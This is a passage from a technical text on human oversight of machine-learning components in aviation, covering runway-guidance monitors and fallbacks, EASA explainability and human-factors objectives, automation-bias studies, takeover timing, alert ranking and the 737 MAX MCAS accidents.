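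A designer can test the runway system for the same weakness. If heavy glare makes the camera image unusable, the image monitor may have nothing to measure and so raise no flag. The software should treat missing data as a reason to stop using camera guidance, and the display should not show a normal state until the monitor has valid data again.

### Repeated switching, mode confusion and unused fallbacks

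A fallback can correct a problem and then hand control back to the component that caused it. A badly trained taxiing network might steer to the right until the monitor intervenes. The fallback returns the aircraft to the centreline, then the network regains control and steers to the right again. Engineers call this repeated switching chattering. Each recovery may be safe, but chattering demands more of the operator and uses the fallback more often, making the fallback more likely to fail. ASTM tells designers to prevent frequent switching and requires them to avoid harmful jolts when control passes between sources.

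Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the vehicle is safe again, from latched systems, which wait for a separate release condition. On a taxiway, that condition might be five seconds close to the centreline with almost no drift. Cofer also checks whether the camera images resemble the training data before the aircraft recovers from a slow or halt command. If afternoon light caused the error, returning to the centreline does not fix it, so checking position alone would allow the network to fail again.

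On final approach, the runway system should usually stay in the fallback until the aircraft lands or goes around. Restoring camera guidance would help little in the short time left, and the pilot would have to adjust to another change close to the ground.

Each additional mode is another chance for pilots to be confused about what the automation is doing. If the runway system could move between any two of its five modes, there would be 20 possible changes. Allowing it to move only down the ladder leaves ten. Even then, the pilot may believe that the autopilot is using radio signals when it is using the camera with reduced authority, because the aircraft behaves much the same in both modes. Designers should therefore remove a mode if pilots in a simulator cannot tell it apart from the modes next to it, even if it is technically useful.

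A fallback that the aircraft rarely uses may fail without anyone noticing. If it fails at random at a constant rate, the average chance that it is broken when needed is roughly half the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. If it breaks once in 100,000 hours on average and is tested before every two-hour flight, that chance is about 1 in 100,000, which matches the earlier estimate. With a test every 1,000 hours, it rises to about 1 in 200. If the aircraft switches to the fallback on 1 approach in 100, the fallback would then be broken when needed on about 50 approaches per million, far more than the number of errors the monitor misses in that estimate.

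ASTM requires the fallback to have its output ready when the monitor selects it, and recommends that the fallback report when it cannot provide that output. The runway system could calculate go-around commands on every approach without using them, which would reveal many faults before the aircraft needed the fallback. This would not test the switch or the pilot, but a self-test before flight can operate the switch, and pilots can practise the whole sequence in a simulator, including a failure at the lowest height from which a go-around should still succeed.

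## What the interface should tell the operator

Training helps pilots only if they can recognise the situation they trained for, and on an approach they have to recognise it largely from the display. A pilot supervising the runway system has to judge what the system is doing, whether it is within its limits, and whether its output is right. A reassuring answer to one does not settle the others. For example, when the camera system follows a taxiway instead of the runway in good light, the autopilot is in the expected mode and conditions are within the ODD, but the guidance is wrong.

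Operational explainability means giving operators information about how a system reached an output, in a form and at a time that suit their task. A pilot on final approach has seconds and mainly needs to know whether to keep following the guidance, while an engineer investigating an incident may have weeks to study the network's internal values.

### EASA's objectives for explanations

Under objective EXP-10 in EASA's Issue 02, applicants work out how much explanation each output needs. EASA expects explanations designed for the task from Level 1B upwards. At Level 1A it relies on existing rules such as CS 25.1302, because such a system should barely change how the operator works. By that reasoning, the runway display needs no special explanation when the pilot flies by it, although in cloud the pilot depends on the outline as heavily as the autopilot would. What the pilot could check without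 an explanation is a better guide than the system's level to whether one is needed.

Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the operator can use it to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that an explanation could include the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, its trade-offs and the sources of its data. Few of these help a pilot make that assessment on final approach. The pilot can compare the intended runway and the data source with other information in the cockpit. The weight the network gave to each edge in the image is useless to the pilot, because nothing in the cockpit shows what that weight should have been.

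Under EXP-11, the interface should present information in a clear and unambiguous form. Suppose the outline around the runway turns amber for any of three reasons: a dirty lens, low sun or a disagreement with the satellite position. The pilot can tell that something is wrong but not whether the guidance is still usable.

EASA tells designers to consider the task, the situation, and the operator's expertise and general trust in the system when deciding how detailed an explanation should be (EXP-13). It observes that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation. That is plausible, but time pressure is a better reason to shorten one. Basing the length on trust is dangerous because a pilot who has seen hundreds of correct approaches would get the least information for checking the next one.

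If a system lets operators adjust how much detail it shows (EXP-14), the designer can set a default level, let operators choose one in advance, or make the display adapt to the situation. Two pilots who share a display need to see the same thing, so they should choose the level while preparing for the approach.

EXP-15 and EXP-16 cover the timing of explanations and their availability on request. EASA recommends informing the crew before the system takes an action that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and accepts one afterwards. Training also counts as advance explanation, because pilots who know how the system works can interpret much of its behaviour themselves.

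Validity (EXP-17) gets one sentence and no suggested method of compliance, but it may be the hardest objective to meet because an explanation is a second output that can itself be wrong. One common kind of explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained parameters with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same map. A map from such a method can highlight the runway convincingly without showing what the network used.

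### A display for the last 150 metres

Suppose an aircraft is 150 metres above the ground, about 40 seconds from touchdown, with the autopilot following the camera. The pilot has selected runway 27 left, but the network has misidentified a taxiway 150 metres to the right of the runway as 27 left. The satellite position is accurate to ten metres.

| Information | Poor display | Better display |
|---|---|---|
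| What is steering | "AI GUIDANCE ACTIVE" | "AUTOPILOT: CAMERA" |
| Where the aircraft is going | A green box around the taxiway | A solid outline where the camera system places the runway, and a dashed one where the satellite position and airport chart place 27 left |
| Whether something is wrong | "CONFIDENCE 95%" | "CAMERA / SATELLITE DISAGREE" |
| Why | A heat map and a written explanation | Nothing until the aircraft is climbing, then details on request |

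The written explanation on the poor display might read, "The network identified the runway from edge features, threshold markings and aspect ratio with a confidence of 95%, after rejecting two other candidate regions." A pilot who reads four words a second needs six seconds to read those 24 words. During that time, the aircraft descends 22 metres and travels 420 metres. Nothing in the explanation would help the pilot notice that the network had mistaken a taxiway for the runway.

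The better display shows the pilot two outlines in different places, with a message that they conflict. The message doesn't identify the camera as the cause, but the conflict alone is enough reason for the pilot to stop using the guidance.

As the aircraft nears the runway, ordinary satellite error moves the two outlines further apart on the display, and a pilot might take the gap for a fault. On a display that shows a 30° field of view across 15 centimetres, each degree takes up 5 millimetres. The 150-metre mistake separates the outlines by about 11 millimetres at 4 kilometres from the runway, but an ordinary error of 10 metres separates them by almost 6 millimetres at 500 metres. The designer could widen the dashed outline into a band that covers the normal error, so that only a solid outline outside the band indicates a fault.

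### Shared situation awareness

At EASA's Level 2B, the system and the pilot redivide the work as they go. Objective HF-01 requires the system to build its own "situation representation" from data about the aircraft, its surroundings and the operator, and to use it to project what will happen next. HF-02 requires the system to strengthen the operator's situation awareness with information that suits the phase of flight, the operator's current task or a request. HF-02 does not require the system to present all the data it holds, since a pilot on approach needs only a fraction of it.

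In HF-03, EASA asks for shared situation awareness, meaning that the operator and the system work from the same understanding of events. EASA wants that understanding to reflect the operator's, and wants the system to change its representation when the operator asks. If the software has loaded runway 27 right but the pilot knows the controller assigned 27 left, the pilot needs to see the discrepancy and be able to correct it.

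The same rule can do harm when the pilot is wrong. Suppose the controller changed the runway to 27 right and the pilot missed the call. If the pilot changes the software's runway from 27 right to 27 left, the software now agrees with the pilot, and the discrepancy that could have exposed the mistake disappears. The designer should let the pilot change the selected runway but keep a separate record of the assigned one, for example from a digital clearance, and keep showing any difference. EASA also asks for user trials to show that the system's representation matches the operator's awareness. Those trials should compare both with the true situation, because agreement on the wrong runway would otherwise count as a success.

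### How often people follow faulty cues

A pilot may never look at the evidence on a display, even if it is good. People show what psychologists call automation bias when they rely on an automated cue instead of looking for information themselves. This leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence.

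In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without a warning. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, although the correct information was on their displays. The researchers also triggered a false engine-fire message while the other engine indications stayed normal, and almost all the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

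Telling some pilots in advance that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and such pilots may simply be more careful. These results suggest that holding operators accountable, as EASA does at Level 2, will not by itself make them check the automation.

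*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students working with and without an automated aid in a simpler flight task. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had the same instruments and no aid. In later simulator work by the same group, two-pilot crews made such errors about as often as pilots flying alone. That weakens the case for relying on a second pilot's judgement if both pilots look at the same display.

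A source's official status also affects whether pilots believe it. In *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, 108 airline, corporate and private pilots described occasions when their sources disagreed. Most conflicts concerned weather, typically between a certified instrument in the panel and an uncertified tablet application. Most pilots trusted the certified system. They acted on it partly because their training and rules required them to and partly because it indicated the greater hazard. These recollections don't show which source was right, but they suggest that pilots would be inclined to trust certified camera guidance over a map on a tablet, even when the guidance mistakenly follows the taxiway and the map is correct.

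EASA expects errors of commission to become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and 2B. It also warns that operators may stop looking up information because they believe the AI "has it covered".

### Showing the situation or giving a command

In-flight icing provides some of the best evidence on how to word advice, because the correct response depends on where the ice is. If ice on the wings causes a stall, the pilot needs to lower the nose and add power. If ice causes the tailplane to stall, the pilot needs to do roughly the opposite. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) noted that pilots find it hard to sense changes in performance and control, and that the sensors then in use mainly detected ice rather than its effect on the aircraft.

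In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder tested two kinds of display with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing problem, and nine had a command display that showed them how to respond. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of icing. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

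Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. Perfection may be too strict a condition if the average result is what matters. Suppose pilots mishandle 20% of situations without an aid, and the two displays have the following effects:

| Advice | Mishandled with a status display | Mishandled with a command display |
|---|---|---|
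| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 30% | 50% |

With these invented figures, pilots do better on average with commands than with a status display once the aid is right more than about 87% of the time. But a learned component's accuracy depends on conditions. If the aid is right only 59% of the time in glare, pilots would mishandle about 23% of those situations with commands and 17% with a status display. Commands would then be worse than no aid in the conditions where the pilot most needs help. For the runway system, this favours showing the deviation from the path rather than telling the pilot to land.

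### Showing changing confidence

A status display can also show how reliable the aid is at that moment. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids* (2006), studied an icing aid based on a neural network. They told 15 instructor pilots only the aid's overall reliability and showed another 15 its continually updated confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator.

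The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, whereas the pilots in the engine-fire experiment did not abandon a wrong course of action. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, likewise argue that appropriate reliance depends on adjusting trust when performance fluctuates or other sources disagree.

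The finding applies only partly to the runway system. In icing, a pilot may have time to try a response, see that it fails and reverse it, but at 60 metres above the ground there is time for only one decision. The benefit also requires a confidence value that falls when accuracy falls, and a network's own score may not do this in glare. If the score stays high, displaying it would encourage the pilot to trust the guidance when it is least accurate.

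Where possible, the designer should base the displayed confidence on a check outside the network, such as agreement with the satellite position, and test it separately in glare, haze and other difficult conditions. A percentage that changes ten times a second is hard to use. Two or three steady states would work better if each had its own procedure. For example, the display could show "camera checked" or "camera unchecked", and the procedure for "camera unchecked" could require a go-around below a set height.

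### Explained and personalised advice for controllers

Air traffic controllers often solve the same conflict between two aircraft in different ways, so researchers can study whether controllers reject advice because they do not understand it or because they would have done something else. MAHALO, a project in SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, varied both how understandable the advice was and how closely it matched the controller's own solution. Its paper *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sorts systems into four categories. These include "Peculiar AI", which does something strange for reasons the controller understands, and "Perfect AI", which does "the right thing" for clear reasons.

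In this scheme, "the right thing" means what the controller would have done. If the system made the same mistake as the controller, and the controller found the system's reasons clear, the system would still belong in the "Perfect AI" box.

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes an experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden that produced usable data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a system that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were on course to meet. The proposal came from a model of the controller's own solutions, a model of the whole group's solutions, or an optimiser that used neither. The controller saw it as a plain line, as a line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings,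 or with the diagram and a written explanation that included the intended separation between the aircraft. Every controller worked through all nine combinations of source and display in two traffic scenarios.

More explanation had no significant overall effect on the controllers' responses, though they tended to be less favourable. The results for personalised advice were inconsistent. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice. In one Italian scenario, they preferred the optimised advice, and with the plain line they rated it as closer to their own solution than the advice meant to be modelled on them.

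The personal models were probably the weak point. The researchers had too little data to train them, so they built them from patterns in only six solutions per conflict, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict consistently. The optimiser also turned aircraft early in Italy and aimed for a separation of about 7 nautical miles, but in Sweden it acted later and aimed for more than 10. These mixed results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable.

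The explanations seem to have made disagreement easier. In the other Italian scenario, when the written explanation was displayed, controllers who normally chose a separation close to the optimiser's typically left its advice unchanged. Those with different habits changed the separation by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. Westin and colleagues argue that the purpose of transparency is to help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, and that better understanding need not raise acceptance. That is a sound standard, but this experiment could not fully apply it, because it varied how closely the advice matched the controllers' preferences and was not designed to test whether they would catch dangerous advice.

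### Whether explanations improve oversight

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept AI advice whether or not it was correct. Their online participants used the advice to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions. They were testing the usual argument for explanations, that an operator who can follow a system's reasoning will notice when it goes wrong. An explanation can sound competent and still support a wrong answer, and a reader who does not check it may treat its presence as a sign of quality.

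*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided. The experiments did not involve pilots, but the same mechanism should apply to them, since they have even less time for a difficult check. It would also explain why a second outline on the runway display is more useful than a heat map. A pilot can compare two outlines at a glance, but would need to be an expert in neural networks to check the heat map.

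When time is short, the best choice is to show the operator evidence they can check. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a prototype cockpit assistant that takes a related approach. After a sudden event startles a lone pilot, the assistant directs the pilot to the relevant instruments, and the pilot stays in charge. Startle disrupts thinking for roughly 20 seconds, in which an aircraft on approach would descend 74 metres, so the prompt has to be very short. Licensed pilots have used the prototype in simulations, but the paper used it mainly to try out a list of 165 design requirements. The paper concludes that the list suits design teams, which is not evidence that pilots avoid wrong advice. The assistant could also point to the wrong instruments, leaving the pilot to study accurate readings from an irrelevant system.

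Offering several options suits slower decisions. Another prototype in the same project helps a crew choose a new destination when weather closes an airport, taking account of runway length, fuel and passengers' connections. In objectives HF-05 and HF-08, EASA asks Level 2B systems to propose alternatives, give reasons and accept a rejection. A crew can compare three airports shown side by side with the remaining fuel and forecast for each. However, the list does not protect the crew from an error that all the options share, such as an outdated wind forecast, and it gives no information about the airports it leaves out.

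The designer can instead ask for the operator's judgement before showing the system's. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a study in which 30 airline pilots replanned routes with different versions of a planning tool. When the tool proposed a poor route early on, pilots were more likely to choose it than when they explored the problem themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment in which online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or request it. Taken together, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the more effective designs least.

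Asking the pilot first takes time and adds work, so it would be a poor design for the last 150 metres, but it fits the start of the approach. Before the camera outline appears, the pilot could enter the assigned runway and the expected position of any parallel runway or taxiway, then check the outline against that entry. This step could become a habit, like a routine callout, so designers should test in trials whether pilots still catch a wrong runway after weeks of correct ones.

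### Spoken interfaces

Voice input lets pilots keep their eyes on the runway and their hands on the controls, but a spoken command leaves nothing to reread. If a pilot says "use radio guidance for two seven left" and the software registers "two seven right", a tone would confirm only that it had registered something. Under HF-10, EASA asks that the system acknowledge the operator's intention and make wrong interpretations easy to detect. The system should therefore read back the runway it registered, and preferably display it too, before it acts.

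EASA distinguishes misunderstanding, in which the listener does not recover the literal meaning, from misinterpretation, in which the listener fills a gap with something the speaker did not intend. A broken radio signal can cause a misunderstanding. A pilot who hears "guidance available" and thinks the autopilot has already connected has misinterpreted the message. HF-11 and HF-12 require the system to detect signs of both in what the operator says and does afterwards, such as an unexpected control input, a repeated request or a quick correction. This method can miss a misinterpretation, because a pilot who wrongly believes that the autopilot is connected may do nothing, and a pilot who understood correctly might also wait.

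Under HF-13, the system should repair a problem once it has confirmed it. It can repeat the message with emphasis on the disputed part, ask a question, add context, or put the information on a screen. Repair by voice takes time. If an instruction, its repetition, the correction and a second repetition take three seconds each, the aircraft descends about 44 metres in those 12 seconds.

Repeating commands back to the pilot also leaves some errors undetected. Suppose the software misrecognises 2% of spoken commands and pilots catch 90% of the wrong repetitions. One command in 500 is then wrong and uncorrected. If the pilot gives five commands on each approach, about one approach in 100 will include such an error. That error rate could be tolerable for a radio frequency that the pilot will soon find to be wrong, but not for the choice of runway.

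A stricter spoken language reduces these errors. In what EASA calls spoken procedural language, each phrase has a fixed order, with the parameter before its value, much like today's radio calls. Pilots have to learn the phrases and remember them, which is harder under stress. Under HF-23, the system should be able to switch from natural to procedural speech when the conversation goes badly. According to the explanation of HF-21, however, procedural speech is no alternative when noise or a stressed voice degrades recognition. Designers can reconcile the two passages by considering what caused the problem. Fixed phrases help when the wording is ambiguous, but much less when an alarm drowns out the pilot's voice.

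A voice interface therefore needs a second channel. HF-21 requires a way to switch from natural speech to other means, and EASA considers a mute button insufficient because the information still has to reach the operator. The system should move the messages to a display, confirm that the replacement works and allow a return to speech. It should also measure how well the conversation is going (HF-22) and stay quiet while the pilot is talking to someone else, unless its message is more urgent (HF-14). For the runway system, the designer could allow spoken requests during the descent, show each one as text, and require a physical control for any change to the guidance on final approach.

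### Teammate or tool

A system that converses, proposes plans and accepts objections begins to resemble a colleague, and regulators disagree about whether to call it one. EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming" and writes in Issue 02 that AI systems "will soon become teammates". It considers communication essential to collaboration at Level 2B but not to cooperation at Level 2A.

One of the guiding principles in the FAA's 2024 roadmap is to avoid personifying AI. The agency wants developers to treat AI as a tool, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it.

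EASA's best argument is that good crews have practices worth copying. Pilots brief each other, repeat instructions and cross-check important actions, and aviation has decades of experience training them to do so. A designer who thinks of the system as part of a team is more likely to ask how the pilot will learn its plan or challenge its conclusion. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the point where AI may stop being "just more automation" between Levels 2A and 2B, where a system can take the initiative and negotiate. It also states that current systems have no understanding or mind, and warns that people may feel they are dealing with a person when they use advanced language models.

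The FAA is concerned that people may expect an AI system to behave like a human colleague. A human co-pilot would mention a lorry on the runway without being asked to look for one, but a network that only finds runways cannot. A pilot who regards the network as a teammate may assume that it would have reported a hazard, and omit a check. In HF-15, EASA asks for systems that use natural speech to inform operators of their limits, because human-like conversation can create unjustified confidence. EASA also chose the term "situation representation" to avoid personifying AI, although HF-03 refers to the system's "situation awareness".

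Much of the disagreement disappears if designers keep the teamwork requirements and drop the persona. Engineers can specify and test a cross-check, a visible plan and a way to reject a proposal without calling the system a colleague. An experiment could test whether the persona itself does harm. Half the pilots could use the runway system with a name and a conversational voice, and half could use it as an instrument with the same information. Researchers would count how many in each group followed its guidance towards a taxiway.

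Until such evidence favours a persona, the FAA's wording is the safer choice for a system that only guides an aircraft to the runway. The message "Camera and satellite positions disagree" gives the pilot two things to check, while "I'm not sure about this approach" encourages the pilot to wonder what the system thinks.

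## Alerts, takeover and override

The message "Camera and satellite positions disagree" helps only if the pilot still has time to act on it. Takeover, the passing of control from automation to a person, is a chain of steps. The monitor detects a problem and the system raises an alert. The pilot notices the alert, understands the problem, decides what to do and acts, and then the aircraft responds. Handing over to a person can serve as a fallback only if

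time before harm > detect + alert + notice + understand + decide + act + vehicle response.

### The time budget on short final approach

Suppose again that the camera guides an aircraft towards a taxiway 150 metres to the right of the runway, and that an airliner with a 12-metre tail is waiting on that taxiway. The pilot could go around, or steer back to the runway by hand and land. The pilot's times in the table are illustrative, and the aircraft's times follow from simple mechanics.

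| Step | Go-around agreed in advance | Landing by hand on the correct runway |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects the error | 1 s | 1 s |
| System raises the alert | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Pilot notices | 1 s | 1 s |
| Pilot understands | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| Pilot decides | 0.5 s | 3 s |
| Pilot acts | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Aircraft responds | 5.7 s | 15 s |
| Total | 9.7 s | 26 s |

In the go-around, the engines take 2 seconds to build up thrust. The aircraft then accelerates upwards at 1 metre per second squared and stops descending after another 3.7 seconds. To land by hand, the pilot has to bank towards the runway and then the other way to line up with it. At 15° of bank, moving 150 metres sideways would take about 15 seconds even if the aircraft could roll instantly.

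If the error appears at a height of 60 metres, the aircraft reaches the height of the tail 13 seconds later, so landing by hand is impossible. The go-around works with 3.3 seconds to spare, but a pilot who spends four more seconds wondering what the alert means uses up that margin. If the error appears below about 48 metres, even the well-prepared go-around fails the test. The test is slightly cautious because the aircraft descends more slowly while it responds, and a fuller calculation gives a limit of 41 metres.

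Handing over to the pilot therefore cannot serve as a fallback in the last seconds of the approach. The designer can make the go-around automatic, which removes the four pilot steps, or require the pilot to stop using camera guidance at a greater height. Conventional automatic landing systems for thick fog are already designed on the same principle. A fail-operational system has enough duplicate equipment to continue the landing by itself after a single failure below a set "alert height". Duplicating the runway network would not give the same protection, so an automatic go-around is the closest equivalent. The pilot then learns from the alert what the aircraft is doing and intervenes only if the manoeuvre goes wrong.

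### Surprise and startle in the cockpit

The pilot's response times vary much more than the aircraft's, and unexpected events lengthen them. Startle is a reflex triggered by a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud bang. Surprise occurs when events do not match what a person expected, and it can happen without any noise.

Richard Thackray reviewed laboratory work on startle for the FAA in 1988. Startle disrupted simple control movements most in the first one to three seconds, but it could impair mental tasks for 30 to 60 seconds. A pilot may therefore be able to push a button soon after an alert but not yet be able to diagnose a fault.

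Martin, Murray and colleagues (2016) tested how startle affects pilots close to the ground in *A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots During Unexpected Critical Events*. Airline pilots flew approaches in which they could not see the runway and had to go around. On one approach, a fire warning and a loud bang came shortly before the decision point. About a third of the pilots reacted late or flew noticeably worse, although every airline pilot practises go-arounds.

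In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded quickly and similarly when the events were presented as in training, but more slowly and with wide variation between pilots when the same events came unexpectedly. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) likewise found that airline pilots had more trouble following the trained recovery from a stall when it surprised them. Designers who measure takeover times with pilots who expect the event will get times that are too short and vary too little.

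Decision time alone can change the outcome of an emergency. After US Airways flight 1549 struck birds over New York in 2009, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had pilots repeat the flight in a simulator. When they turned back immediately, they reached a runway in about half of the attempts. In the one attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow for recognising the problem and choosing a response, the pilot did not reach a runway.

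### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover far more often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a request or critical event to the driver's first intervention, by braking, steering or pressing a button.

The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Much of the spread came from differences in urgency. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 in the least urgent, because drivers with more time used it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. One experiment near the top of the range gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so its long times do not show that they could not have responded faster.

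| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert only | 1.41 s shorter |

The estimates for the effects of closed eyes and of the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Most of the experiments tested each participant more than once, and practice shortens their average takeover times. This is a problem for designers, because a real failure will usually be the driver's first.

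Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, since accidents come from the slowest responses. For example, if individual takeover times averaged 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds and followed a right-skewed lognormal distribution, one driver in 100 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 1,000 would need more than about 10. The reported averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

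Some of the studies also found that drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The measured response time ends when the driver first uses the controls deliberately, which may be several seconds before the vehicle is safe.

Pilots are trained, and they should be watching the approach rather than reading a phone. On the other hand, nearly all the driving experiments took place in simulators, where participants may expect something to happen. The averages are therefore a poor estimate for the runway system, although practice, posture and the form of the alert probably matter in both cars and aircraft.

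### The transition period for automated cars

Car regulators have made the time budget a rule. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The original regulation took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand" with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It has to escalate the demand within 4 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. It has to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting the manoeuvre, but may start at once if the car or the system has a severe failure. The system keeps driving throughout.

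Ten seconds is close to what earlier reviews of driver experiments recommended. One judged less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand.

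The ten-second transition to the driver works only because the system can handle sudden dangers by itself. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 to stop at the manoeuvre's normal maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared, but the minimum detection range at that speed is only 150 metres. If the sensors first detect a stationary lorry at that distance, the car reaches it in about four seconds, so it has to brake without waiting for the driver. At 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 130 metres.

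For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the driving system has to request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. The same rule would suit the runway system, which would have to hand over to the pilot while the aircraft could still complete a safe go-around if the pilot did nothing.

### Ranking alerts

An alert can save time if its form shows how urgent the problem is. CS 25.1322, EASA's specification for alerting the crew on large aeroplanes, ranks alerts by how soon the crew has to know and respond.

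| Alert | What the crew has to do | Colour | Example from the runway system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Be aware immediately and respond immediately | Red | Camera and satellite positions disagree below 150 metres |
| Caution | Be aware immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow | The same disagreement 5 kilometres from the runway |
| Advisory | Be aware; may need to respond afterwards | Neither red nor green | Camera lens needs cleaning, before the approach begins |

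Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Whether an alert is a warning or a caution depends on the response the situation requires, so the same fault can be a caution at one height and a warning at another.

The warning could read "GO AROUND". A go-around is a sound response to a wrong runway, a blocked camera or a faulty satellite receiver, and the pilot has no time to find out which of these caused the warning. Commands did harm in the icing experiments, where the right response depended on the cause.

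One failure can set off many alerts. In 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged several other systems. The five pilots on the flight deck took about 50 minutes to work through the resulting messages and procedures. They had that much time because the aircraft was still controllable, but a crew on final approach would not have it.

CS 25.1322 requires designers to rank alerts by priority within each category and to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary ones. Many airliners hold back less urgent alerts during take-off and landing. Software can also group the consequences of a fault under its cause. If the runway camera froze, the system might report a rejected image, a position disagreement, a change of mode and an autopilot disconnection within a second or two, but the pilot would need one alert for all four.

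Grouping alerts can hide a second, unrelated fault if that fault produces an alert the software has learned to treat as a consequence of the first. Designers should therefore suppress an alert only if their failure analysis shows that the first fault explains it. The crew also needs a way to silence a false alert that will not stop. CS 25.1322 requires one where a failed alerting function would interfere with safe flight, but the control must not be so easy to reach that pilots press it by reflex. Ranking alerts cannot make up for a poor monitor, because an alert that is usually false will lose its effect whatever its colour.

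### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two accidents show what can happen when a design depends on a takeover that nobody has tested realistically. The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the control column felt at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail.

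MCAS was conventional software with no learned component. When it received a false angle of attack, it did what its specification required.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° too high, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the type.

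A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column, but if the angle of attack still appeared too high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5° from its current position. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset its movements.

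Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds, either by trimming against it or by cutting off power to the stabiliser motor. It therefore rated the failure as no worse than major in normal flight. A catastrophic rating would have made the single sensor unacceptable, so Boeing was in effect relying on the crew's assumed reaction instead of a second sensor.

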